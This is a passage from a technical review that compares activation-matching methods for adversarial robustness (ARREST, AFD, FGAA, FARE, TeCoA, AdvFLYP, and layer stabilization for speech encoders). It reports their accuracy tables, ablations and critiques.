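| ARREST | 90.24 | 50.20 | 73.05 | 24.32 |

ARREST has the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, but AWP and LBGAT are more robust. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 2.0 points higher than LBGAT's and its accuracy under attack is 2.0 points lower, so neither method is clearly better. ARREST is much more robust than earlier methods with similar clean accuracy. Four of the methods Suzuki and colleagues compared had at least 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the most robust of them reached only 36.64% under AutoAttack.

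ARREST also improves accuracy when training uses additional images. A method called RST, which adds images with machine-generated labels, reached 91.62% clean accuracy and 54.81% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Adding ARREST raised these to 93.17% and 55.73%. Clean accuracy was still about two points below that of a normally trained network.

The ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the starting point, the matching loss and noisy replay:

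| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 84.71 | 44.19 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 84.08 | 45.36 | 87.54 | 48.74 |
| Fine-tuning + matching | 85.11 | 46.01 | 88.52 | 50.20 |
| Fine-tuning + noisy replay | 85.52 | 45.29 | 88.94 | 48.63 |
| ARREST (both) | 86.63 | 46.14 | 90.24 | 50.20 |

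For the larger network, most of the gain in robustness over adversarial training from scratch comes from fine-tuning a normally trained network, before any matching. Fine-tuning alone adds 4.7 points, but this may be an overestimate because Suzuki and colleagues took the from-scratch result from RobustBench, and its training settings probably differed from theirs. With ResNet-18, fine-tuning alone added only 1.2 points.

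Matching improves both clean and robust accuracy, by 1.0 and 1.5 points respectively for the larger network. Noisy replay improves clean accuracy but has almost no effect on robustness. Waseda and colleagues trained a similar method, AR-AT, five times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half a point. Given that variation, the 1.5-point gain from matching is probably real, but the 0.7-point gain for ResNet-18 could be due to chance.

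Plain fine-tuning kept the clean activations fairly similar to the original network's, with a cosine similarity of 0.753. The full method raised this to 0.901, an angle of about 26°. Matching accounted for nearly all of the increase, since adding it raised the similarity to 0.894, while adding only noisy replay raised it to 0.764.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that preserving the original activations raises clean accuracy. Their ablation only partly supports this, because noisy replay raised clean accuracy more than matching did but hardly changed the similarity. Noisy replay also attacks fewer of the training images, which is a simpler explanation for its gain.

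ARREST might do better if it matched more than one layer. When Waseda and colleagues matched every activation in the last stage of WideResNet-34-10 instead of only the last hidden layer, AR-AT's clean accuracy rose from 88.87% to 90.81%, and its accuracy under twenty-step PGD barely changed. Also matching the stage before that one gave 88.95% clean accuracy and reduced accuracy under PGD by 1.8 points.

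AR-AT's results also make it unclear whether ARREST needs a frozen reference. AR-AT trains a model from scratch and uses the model's own current activations as targets, yet it performed about as well as ARREST with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, reaching 90.89% clean accuracy and 50.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. Averaging the weights during training lowered clean accuracy to 90.06% and raised AutoAttack accuracy to 54.03%.

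### When the starting network hasn't learned the task

ARREST fine-tunes a network that already classifies the same images well. Engineers often want to teach a general pretrained network a new task and robustness at the same time instead. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that this can fail badly. They adversarially fine-tuned six pretrained networks on five image datasets, without activation matching.

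On a dataset of aircraft models, a Swin transformer reached only 7.7% clean accuracy when every training image was attacked with a budget of 4/255. Strong attacks delayed learning of the new task. With this budget, accuracy began to rise at around epoch 10 on Caltech, a dataset of varied objects, but only after epoch 30 on the aircraft dataset.

Ngnawé and colleagues' solution is to start with clean images and gradually increase the attack budget. This raised the Swin transformer's clean accuracy on the aircraft to 73.8%, and its accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 32.0%. But on a dataset of dog breeds, it raised the same network's clean accuracy from 61.9% to 72.7% and lowered its accuracy under attack from 26.9% to 24.3%.

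Noisy replay may also help by making some early training examples easier. But activation matching can't solve the problem by itself if the reference model hasn't learned the task. Its activations are then poor targets, and a correctness filter would have no meaningful answers to check. Fine-tuning the network normally on the new task first would give ARREST a suitable reference model.

### AFD and the growing activation gap

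*Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that clean and adversarial activations moved further apart during adversarial fine-tuning. The paper measured the gap as the largest difference in any single entry of the last hidden layer. This gap grew under plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning with matching, and ARREST, ending at 0.236 for plain fine-tuning and 0.453 for ARREST.

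Zhou and colleagues argue that a robust network should extract the same features from a clean image and its attacked version, so the gap that grows between these features during fine-tuning limits robustness. But in their CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18, ARREST was slightly more robust than plain fine-tuning, even though its gap was almost twice as large. They also report that fine-tuning methods always performed best in the last epoch, after the gap had grown.

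The way the gap is measured may explain some of this. Doubling the length of every activation doubles the gap but has little effect on which class gets the highest score. ARREST penalizes only the angle between activations, so its activations can grow longer without penalty.

Their method, AFD, tries to remove the part of the adversarial activation that leads to the wrong answer. During training, it adds two linear maps, $D_1$ and $D_2$, after the last hidden layer:

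$$f_1 = D_1\,a^{\theta}(x'), \qquad f_2 = D_2\,a^{\theta}(x').$$

The first vector, $f_1$, should keep the information needed for the right answer, and $f_2$ should capture the confusing part. If $W$ is the final classifier, training uses three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathrm{CE}(W f_2,\ y_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\,d\big(f_1,\ \mathrm{sg}[f_2]\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \mathrm{CE}(W f_1,\ y) + 25\,d\big(f_1,\ a^{0}(x)\big).$$

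CE is the cross-entropy loss, $d$ is the angular distance, and $y_{\text{wrong}}$ is the wrong class to which $f_1$ gives the highest score.

- $\mathcal{L}_1$, with a weight of 0.05, trains $f_2$ to predict that wrong class. It updates only $D_2$, so the rest of the network doesn't learn to make the mistake.
- $\mathcal{L}_2$, with a weight of 0.25, pushes $f_1$ away from $f_2$.
- $\mathcal{L}_3$ trains $f_1$ to predict the right class and aligns it with the original network's activation on the clean image.

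For example, suppose $f_1$ is $(1.3, 0.7)$, the reference activation is $(2, 0)$, and $f_2$ points towards the second class at $(0, 1)$. Aligning $f_1$ with the reference and pushing it away from $f_2$ both turn it towards the first class. In a real network, where activations have hundreds of entries, these two changes can turn $f_1$ in different directions.

After training, AFD discards $D_2$ and multiplies $D_1$ into the final classifier, so the finished network is no larger than the original. The alignment applies to $f_1$, so it constrains the hidden activation $a^{\theta}(x')$ only through $D_1$. Like ARREST, AFD takes its targets from one late layer of the frozen original network and does not filter out examples which that network misclassified.

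The separation is incomplete. With ResNet-18 on clean images, $f_1$ gave 84.9% accuracy and $f_2$ gave 39.1% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 they gave 65.7% and 58.2%. On CIFAR-100, the supposedly confusing component $f_2$ therefore still contained most of the information about the right class. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a linear map has difficulty separating so many classes in such small images.

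### AFD's results

The table shows clean accuracy before the slash and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 after it, both in percent. Zhou and colleagues reran ARREST for this comparison.

| Network and method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | | | |
| PGD training | 84.43 / 43.68 | 59.09 / 20.67 | 52.12 / 16.79 |
| TRADES | 82.37 / 48.52 | 55.47 / 23.49 | 49.28 / 17.06 |
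| Plain fine-tuning | 83.93 / 45.48 | 60.83 / 21.96 | 52.75 / 16.76 |
| Fine-tuning + ARREST's matching | 84.71 / 46.09 | 65.54 / 22.92 | 57.17 / 16.68 |
| ARREST | 85.71 / 46.23 | 67.00 / 21.34 | 60.36 / 12.58 |
| AFD | 84.88 / 47.40 | 65.69 / 23.05 | 57.41 / 17.73 |
| **WideResNet-34-10** | | | |
| PGD training | 86.35 / 45.81 | 60.30 / 22.65 | 54.24 / 16.51 |
| TRADES | 85.68 / 49.22 | 57.67 / 25.25 | 49.22 / 18.51 |
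| Plain fine-tuning | 87.42 / 48.49 | 64.92 / 23.59 | 57.17 / 18.02 |
| Fine-tuning + ARREST's matching | 88.54 / 49.57 | 68.50 / 25.28 | 60.92 / 19.01 |
| ARREST | 88.42 / 49.45 | 69.52 / 24.55 | 65.07 / 16.67 |
| AFD | 88.08 / 51.62 | 68.51 / 27.62 | 63.89 / 19.13 |

AFD was more robust than ARREST in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.2 points, but its clean accuracy was 0.3 to 3.0 points lower. AFD beat PGD training on both robustness and clean accuracy in every comparison. TRADES was slightly more robust than AFD with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but AFD had much higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

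On Tiny-ImageNet, ARREST was less robust than plain fine-tuning with both networks. Matching without noisy replay left robustness almost unchanged in ResNet-18 and improved it by a point in WideResNet-34-10, so the matching loss probably isn't the cause. A noisy-replay threshold that works on CIFAR-10 may replace too many attacks with noise on a harder dataset.

An ablation with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 tested AFD's two parts separately:

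| Training | Clean | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.93 | 51.40 | 45.48 |
| + separation only | 84.63 | 52.68 | 46.88 |
| + alignment only | 84.61 | 51.71 | 46.81 |
| AFD (both) | 84.88 | 52.70 | 47.40 |

Alignment alone raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 points, and separation alone raised it by 1.4. Together they raised it by 1.9, so the gains overlap. Adding alignment to separation increased clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and robust accuracy by 0.5, which is within the variation that Waseda and colleagues found between repeated runs of AR-AT.

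The alignment-only version is almost the same method as fine-tuning with ARREST's matching loss, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.7 points higher, so implementation details can matter as much as some of the differences in the ablation. Zhou and colleagues also averaged AFD's weights during training. If they didn't do the same for the methods they compared it with, some of AFD's advantage may come from the averaging.

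Raising the alignment weight from 2 to 30 increased clean accuracy and reduced accuracy under PGD, each by less than 0.6 points. AFD's final activation gap was 0.212, only slightly smaller than the 0.236 of plain fine-tuning, even though its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.9 points higher. The comparison of gaps is imperfect because AFD's gap uses $f_1$, which $D_1$ may have rescaled.

AFD trains quickly. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 1,510 seconds, including the initial 100 epochs of normal training, compared with 1,310 for ARREST, 4,440 for PGD training and 6,360 for TRADES. If a normally trained network is already available, AFD takes only about 920 seconds. Zhou and colleagues did not test it on the full ImageNet dataset.

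### Fine-Grained Activation Alignment

Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA*, compare which channels are active on clean and adversarial images, instead of measuring a distance between activations. A channel is one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces. They average each channel over all positions in the image and count it as active if its average is at least $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, of the highest channel average for that image. The overlap ratio is

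$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{|A(x) \cap A(x')|}{|A(x) \cup A(x')|},$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of active channels. Suppose four channels have averages of 10, 4, 1 and 2 on the clean image and 10, 1, 3 and 2 on the attacked one. The threshold is about 1.35 in both cases. Channels 1, 2 and 4 are active on the clean image and channels 1, 3 and 4 on the attacked one. Two channels appear in both sets and four appear in at least one, so the ratio is 0.5.

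The ratio doesn't change when every activation doubles, which avoids one problem with Zhou's measure. But it misses changes that don't cross the threshold, such as a fall in channel 2 from 4 to 1.4.

Kuang and colleagues found that adversarial training nearly doubled the overlap ratio in two classes of CIFAR-10. To increase it further, they put small modules near the end of the network. Each module contains a linear classifier that predicts the class from the activations at that point. The module then multiplies each activation by the classifier's weight for the correct class during training, or for the predicted class at test time. Activations that support the class become larger, and the others shrink or change sign.

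The training loss is the usual classification loss on adversarial examples plus the modules' own classification losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y) + \frac{\lambda}{\Gamma}\sum_{\gamma=1}^{\Gamma} \mathrm{CE}\big(A_\gamma(x'),\ y\big).$$

Here $A_\gamma(x')$ is the list of class scores from module $\gamma$. ResNet-18 has two modules ($\Gamma = 2$), and $\lambda$ is 2. Despite its name, the method isn't activation matching in the sense of ARREST or AFD, because it has no reference model and no penalty on the distance between clean and adversarial activations.

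On CIFAR-10, Kuang and colleagues report that the modules raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.60% to 86.19% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.20% to 62.68%. The AutoAttack figures aren't credible. Suzuki and colleagues, Waseda and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all found that ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training reached between 42% and 45% under AutoAttack. In one of Kuang's own tests, the same network's accuracy under ordinary PGD was also about ten points lower than 56.20%, even though PGD should be the weaker attack.

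The other attacks also seem to have failed. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to give a wrong class a higher score than the right one, was 86.62%, slightly above clean accuracy. When PGD targeted only the network's final output, accuracy rose to 92.34%. A likely reason is that choosing weights by the predicted class is a discrete step that the attack's gradients can't pass through.

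When the attacks targeted the first module instead, accuracy fell to 40.92% under twenty-step PGD and 38.48% under a longer version. Adversarial training without the modules scored 45.50% and 42.75% in another of Kuang's tests. The modules may therefore have made the network easier to attack, but its weakness harder to detect with standard attacks.

For the same reason, the results can't show whether a higher overlap ratio makes a network more robust. Kuang and colleagues report that the ratio and robustness tend to rise together across defences, but many of their robustness figures come from these attacks.

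### The fragile-features objection

A more basic objection to both ARREST and AFD is that their targets come from an ordinary network, whose clean activations depend partly on fragile patterns that an attacker can reverse. Copying those activations may preserve the weakness that robustness training is meant to remove.

These patterns are the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, who define them formally for two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

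$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Fragile features pass the first test but fail the second.

One of their experiments supports the objection. For each training image, they altered the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same last-hidden-layer activation in a trained network. They gave the altered image the training image's label, then trained a new network normally on these altered images. The new network had good clean accuracy whether the activations came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one, but it had considerable robustness in the first case and almost none in the second.

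The activations of an ordinary network can therefore pass on its fragile features. But Ilyas and colleagues changed the images to fit a fixed network and then trained on them without any attack. ARREST and AFD instead change the network and compare its activation on an attacked image with the target.

Suppose one entry of the reference activation is $+1$ on a clean image but depends on a fragile pattern, so that an attack changes it to $-1$. The adapted network can treat this entry in three ways:

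| How the adapted network computes the entry | Squared error on the clean image | Squared error on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| From the same fragile pattern | 0 | 4 |
| Always outputs 0 | 1 | 1 |
| From a stable pattern that predicts the same value | 0 | 0 |

A loss that compares only clean activations is the same for the first and third options. Matching activations on attacked images gives the fragile option the highest loss, so training pushes the network to compute the same value from more stable evidence.

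Stable patterns may not be enough to reproduce the target, though. If the fragile entry agrees with the label on 90% of images and the stable patterns reveal only the label, the best output is 0.8 for one class and $-0.8$ for the other, which gives an average squared error of 0.36. The network can reduce this error on the training images only by memorizing individual images or by using the fragile pattern when the attack hasn't fully reversed it.

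The experiments mostly support the reply to the objection. Matching an ordinary network's clean activations increased robustness in the ablations of both ARREST and AFD, whereas robustness should have fallen if the objection were right. AFD's robustness did fall slightly at higher alignment weights, which is consistent with the objection but could also mean that the matching loss outweighed the classification loss.

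AR-AT provides stronger evidence that a fragile reference can supply useful targets. Its targets come from a version of the network that differs only in having its own batch normalization for clean images. When Waseda and colleagues tested that version on its own, it had 92.84% clean accuracy but 1.98% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. The version trained to match it had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% under the same attack. AR-AT passes the adversarial activation through a small extra network before comparing it with the target, so the activation itself doesn't have to equal the target. It also trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so matching isn't the only source of robustness.

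A robust reference might still be better than an ordinary one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) studies networks that come with a proof that small perturbations can't change some of their answers. Its students match a teacher's clean activations, and the teacher's robustness was crucial for the best results. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the teacher's clean activations were also better targets than its activations on adversarial images. However, a robust teacher usually has lower clean accuracy, and ARREST and AFD use an ordinary network as the reference mainly to keep clean accuracy high.

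Another option is to match only the stable part of the activation. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, use two small networks to split activations into robust and non-robust parts. One part learns to predict the right class on both clean and attacked inputs, and the other learns to predict the wrong class on attacked ones. A further loss pulls the robust parts of the clean and adversarial activations together and pushes them away from the non-robust parts:

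$$\max\big(\|r - r'\|_2 - \|r - n\|_2 + m,\ 0\big).$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are the robust parts for the clean and attacked inputs, $n$ is a non-robust part, and $m$ is the margin by which $n$ should be further from $r$ than $r'$ is.

With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, this method had 94.3% accuracy on clean images and 93.8% under AutoAttack. These figures aren't comparable with those for ARREST or AFD, because the attacker could see the original network but not the added adapter. Wu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker obtains the adapter, robustness falls to that of the original network, which is close to zero for a normally trained classifier.

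## Pretrained encoders trained without labels

An encoder turns an input into a vector, called an embedding, that other systems use. CLIP's image encoder, a common example, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, without a fixed list of classes. People use it for image classification and image search, and to encode images for chatbots such as LLaVA.

An encoder pretrained without labels has no single set of right answers, and training it to classify attacked images for one task can make it less useful for others. Its original embedding of the clean image is a more natural target, because systems built on the encoder already use that embedding. But an embedding can be judged right or wrong only for a chosen task, so engineers can't directly filter for correctly classified images.

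### FARE

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, FARE. It freezes a copy of CLIP's image encoder and trains a second copy with a single loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|a^{\theta}(x+\delta) - a^{0}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $a$ is the final embedding. The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from the original clean embedding, and training then reduces that distance. FARE uses no labels in either the attack or the training, whereas ARREST's attack is designed to cause misclassification. FARE takes its targets from the model's own activations during training, but it matches only one layer and doesn't filter out misclassified examples.

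FARE's loss partly penalizes drift on clean inputs, even though it has no separate term for this. The attacker may choose $\delta = 0$, so the maximum is always at least as large as the drift of the clean embedding. In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum and may miss some of this drift. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) adds an explicit clean penalty in a method for robot-control models. The method trains the encoder on adversarial patches, then puts it back into the robot's model without further training.

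To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with the embeddings of texts such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training examples for the new classes. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change in the image embedding can't change these similarities much. For any text embedding $t$,

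$$\big|\cos(a^{\theta}(x), t) - \cos(a^{0}(x), t)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|a^{0}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|a^{\theta}(x) - a^{0}(x)\big\|_2.$$

If the original embedding has length 20 and the new one is at distance 1 from it, each similarity can change by at most 0.1, so a class that led by more than 0.2 still has the highest similarity. The proof uses only the two vectors, so the bound also holds when the new embedding comes from an attacked image.

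### TeCoA and the original results

TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, does use labels. It trains CLIP's image encoder to classify attacked ImageNet images correctly, using text prompts for the 1,000 classes. Schlarmann and colleagues object that training with only those 1,000 texts can distort the embedding's relation to every other text. They also object that TeCoA uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on an embedding's length. Tripling an embedding would leave TeCoA's loss unchanged but greatly change the input to LLaVA, which uses the encoder's unnormalized output.

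For the comparison, they trained both methods on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet and averaged over 13 other datasets. The numbers in the first column are the training budgets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
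|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, where it was trained with labels. On the other datasets, FARE has about seven points more clean accuracy at either training budget, and neither encoder is consistently more robust. FARE's half-point lead under the strongest attack comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class medical image dataset on which both encoders perform at chance. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA trained at 4/255 both score about 31% under that attack.

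FARE preserves the embedding better for some kinds of image than for others. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 25.4% with FARE trained at 2/255 and 18.3% with FARE trained at 4/255. The loss constrains the encoder only on the training images, which are everyday photographs from ImageNet and don't look much like satellite images.

Schlarmann and colleagues also measured how far the embeddings had moved, using 500 ImageNet validation images. After training at 4/255, the mean squared distance between the new and original clean embeddings was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA. Under attack, the distances from the original clean embeddings rose to 81.9 and 335.0, compared with 903.8 for the original CLIP. TeCoA's encoder was fairly robust even though its clean embeddings were far from the original ones, so a large distance from the frozen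 reference doesn't have to mean poor robustness. It is still a problem for systems that rely on the original embedding.

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA, one such system, without retraining anything else. They averaged LLaVA's scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. With the original encoder, it scored 76.2 on clean images and 1.0 under attack at 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it scored 65.0 on clean images and 26.3 under attack, compared with 55.2 and 24.0 for TeCoA. LLaVA reads the vectors of all image patches from the second-to-last layer, whereas FARE's loss covers only the class token at the end. Matching all the tokens in early experiments used more memory and didn't improve results.

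They also tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 images for each sentence. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none with FARE or TeCoA trained at that budget. These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. With 500 steps at 2/255, the success rate against the original encoder dropped from 100% to 59.3%, so a weaker test would have made an undefended model look partly robust.

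### Newer comparisons

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness training should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image–caption pairs from the web. It perturbs all the images in a batch together so that they match their own captions less well than the other captions, then trains the image encoder to restore the right matches.

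The full version adds two penalties, one that keeps the similarities between images and captions stable and one that matches embeddings. The embedding penalty measures how far the adapted model's embedding of an attacked image is from two references: the adapted model's embedding of the clean image and the original CLIP's embedding of the same attacked image. The second reference is unusual because it isn't a clean activation, but it can still be useful. The attacker optimized the perturbation against the adapted model, so the perturbation may affect the original less.

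Xing and colleagues compared the methods on 14 datasets and averaged robust accuracy over three attacks, including AutoAttack. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) made a similar comparison on 16 datasets and added its own method, TRAG. Both comparisons used the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and attacks of size 1/255. PMG-AFT is a version of TeCoA that also keeps the model's predictions close to the original CLIP's.

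| Method | 14 datasets, clean | 14 datasets, attacked | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.00 | 56.31 | 38.43 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 34.87 | 59.58 | 42.72 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 22.08 | 61.90 | 38.66 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 35.61 | – | – |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.84 | 38.39 | – | – |
| TRAG | – | – | 63.66 | 44.39 |

In tests by Xing and colleagues, FARE has the highest clean accuracy of the defended models, less than three points below the original CLIP's 62.03%, but is much less robust than the others. The high clean accuracy is well supported, since FARE also beat TeCoA on clean images in the other comparisons, but the low robustness is not. Cui and colleagues found FARE and TeCoA about equally robust at this budget, as did Schlarmann and colleagues, who measured 38.0% for FARE and 38.2% for TeCoA with an encoder of the same size.

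The training settings may explain the difference. Xing and colleagues trained with two-step PGD, and Schlarmann and colleagues with ten-step PGD. TeCoA's original version also used two steps, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopts the ten-step settings for TeCoA because they work better. But Schlarmann and colleagues found 38.2% robust accuracy on new datasets with both versions of TeCoA, so a weak training attack would explain the difference only if it hurt FARE in particular.

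A plausible reason why it would is that the adapted encoder is identical to the frozen one at the start of training. The distance that FARE's attack maximizes is therefore zero at the clean image, and so is its gradient. The attack needs a random starting point, and the gradient gives little guidance for the first steps. TeCoA's classification loss already has a useful gradient at the clean image.

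An ablation of AdvFLYP tested its two penalties separately. With neither penalty, clean accuracy was 54.27% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.94%. Adding only the embedding penalty raised clean accuracy to 57.50% but barely changed robust accuracy (35.01%). Adding only the similarity penalty raised robust accuracy to 37.40% and slightly lowered clean accuracy to 53.86%. The embedding penalty, which matches activations, therefore mainly preserved the model's original abilities, and the robustness came from other parts of the loss.

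Xing and colleagues also report that TGA, the version of CLIP that keeps its attention similar to the original's, had about 38% accuracy under each of the two gradient-based attacks but 0.07% under AutoAttack. This gap is a reason to distrust some earlier figures for TGA.

Cui and colleagues explain that matching embeddings with Euclidean distance penalizes changes that don't affect an image's similarity to the class texts. If $r$ is the image embedding, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta r$ is its change, the similarity to a text embedding $t$ changes by $t^\top \Delta r$. Suppose the text embeddings for two classes are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. A change along the third axis affects neither similarity, but the matching loss penalizes it as much as a change of the same size towards the wrong class. Matching the predicted probabilities instead avoids this, but it protects only the similarities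 to the chosen texts, and the third axis might matter for another task.

TRAG slightly varies the input to CLIP's text encoder, records the directions in which the text embeddings move, and penalizes changes in the image embedding more strongly along those directions. At 2/255 it had 59.60% clean and 35.09% robust accuracy, compared with 57.09% and 29.34% for FARE. TRAG also trains with ImageNet labels, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from weighting the directions.

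*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) also found that labels helped on the training task and hurt elsewhere. It compared supervised and label-free robustness training for encoders that turn images into discrete codes. Supervised training gave the best clean and robust accuracy on the training dataset, but clean performance fell severely when the encoder was put back into a larger model for other tasks. Label-free training also improved robustness on other datasets.

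Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, try to combine the benefits of FARE and TeCoA by training an encoder of each kind side by side. The FARE encoder learns to match the TeCoA encoder's class scores on clean images, and the TeCoA encoder learns to match the FARE encoder's embeddings of clean images. The final encoder is a running average of their weights, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it is better than either encoder trained alone.

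### Stabilizing every layer of a speech encoder

Matching only the final embedding is a natural choice if later systems use only that embedding, but engineers often use all of a speech encoder's layers. They freeze the encoder and, for each new task, train a weighted mixture of the layers followed by a linear classifier. TransferBreaker could match one layer because its task was known, but here nobody knows which layers a future task will use.

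Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, therefore train every layer to be stable. For each layer $\ell$, let $d_\ell$ be the squared distance between the adapted model's activations on a clean recording and on its attacked version, divided by the typical squared size of that layer's activations in the original model. Let $g_\ell$ be the distance between the adapted and original models' clean activations, scaled in the same way. With $L$ layers, the loss is

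$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e^{\beta d_\ell}\Big] \;+\; 0.2\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} g_\ell.$$

The first term is close to the largest $d_\ell$ when $\beta$ is large. Training uses $\beta = 30$. If three layers have $d_\ell$ values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the first term is then about 0.46, while the ordinary average is 0.23. Training therefore concentrates on the least stable layers.

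This loss separately penalizes two gaps that FARE combines into one distance from the frozen reference. The first is drift, the gap between the adapted model's activations on clean recordings and the frozen copy's. The second is the gap between the adapted model's activations on attacked recordings and its own activations on clean ones. The method matches activations at all layers during training but doesn't limit the targets to correctly classified data.

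Limiting how far an attack can move the worst-affected layer also limits how far it can move any mixture of layers a later task might learn. If an attack moves one layer by 0.1 and another by 0.6, an equal mixture moves by at most 0.35, and no mixture can move by more than 0.6. The classifier's answer stays the same as long as the mixture moves less than its distance to the nearest boundary between classes.

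Mousavi and colleagues trained three encoders, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, on 100 hours of unlabelled speech. They tested each on keyword spotting, intent classification, speaker identification and emotion recognition. They limited the attack perturbations to 30 decibels below the speech, or about 3% of its amplitude. They counted a recording as robustly classified only if the model classified it correctly under all four attacks, two of which they designed against this defence.

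Over the 12 combinations of encoder and task, robust accuracy rose by 46.4 points on average and clean accuracy fell by 2.1. For example, Wav2Vec2's robust accuracy in keyword spotting rose from 5.5% to 62.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.7%. A FARE-style version that matched only the last layer reached 39.7% robust accuracy on that task.

The table shows ablation results for Wav2Vec2, averaged over the four tasks. All changes are relative to the undefended encoder, and "movement" is how far the strongest attack moves the mixed activation.

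| Training | Change in movement | Clean accuracy, points | Robust accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | −37.5% | −3.0 | +22.6 |
| All layers, equal weights | −72.9% | −2.2 | +39.3 |
| All layers, emphasis on the worst | −81.8% | −2.1 | +43.8 |
| Emphasis on the worst, no clean penalty | −93.2% | −20.8 | +13.5 |

Matching more layers accounts for most of the improvement, and emphasizing the worst layer adds 4.5 points. In the last row, a smaller activation gap makes the model worse. Without the clean penalty, the encoder can reduce how far its activations move by shrinking them, which is a form of partial collapse.

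The last-layer versions are at a disadvantage because the later tasks also use layers that their training did not stabilize. The result is therefore good evidence for matching all layers when later tasks combine them, but not when those tasks use only the final output. Mousavi and colleagues repeated the training for the later tasks but not for the encoder, so the variation they report is probably too small. This makes the 4.5-point difference less certain but hardly affects a difference of 20 points.

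In a second stage, they adjusted each task's classifier to move its boundaries further from the clean examples. This raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points without using adversarial examples, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Adversarially training all of Wav2Vec2 for each task still gave higher robust accuracy, at 63.0% compared with 50.4%, but took 10.7 GPU hours per task. The two-stage method took 18.9 GPU hours once and then 0.37 per task, so it uses less GPU time in total for two or more tasks.

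### How strongly to anchor

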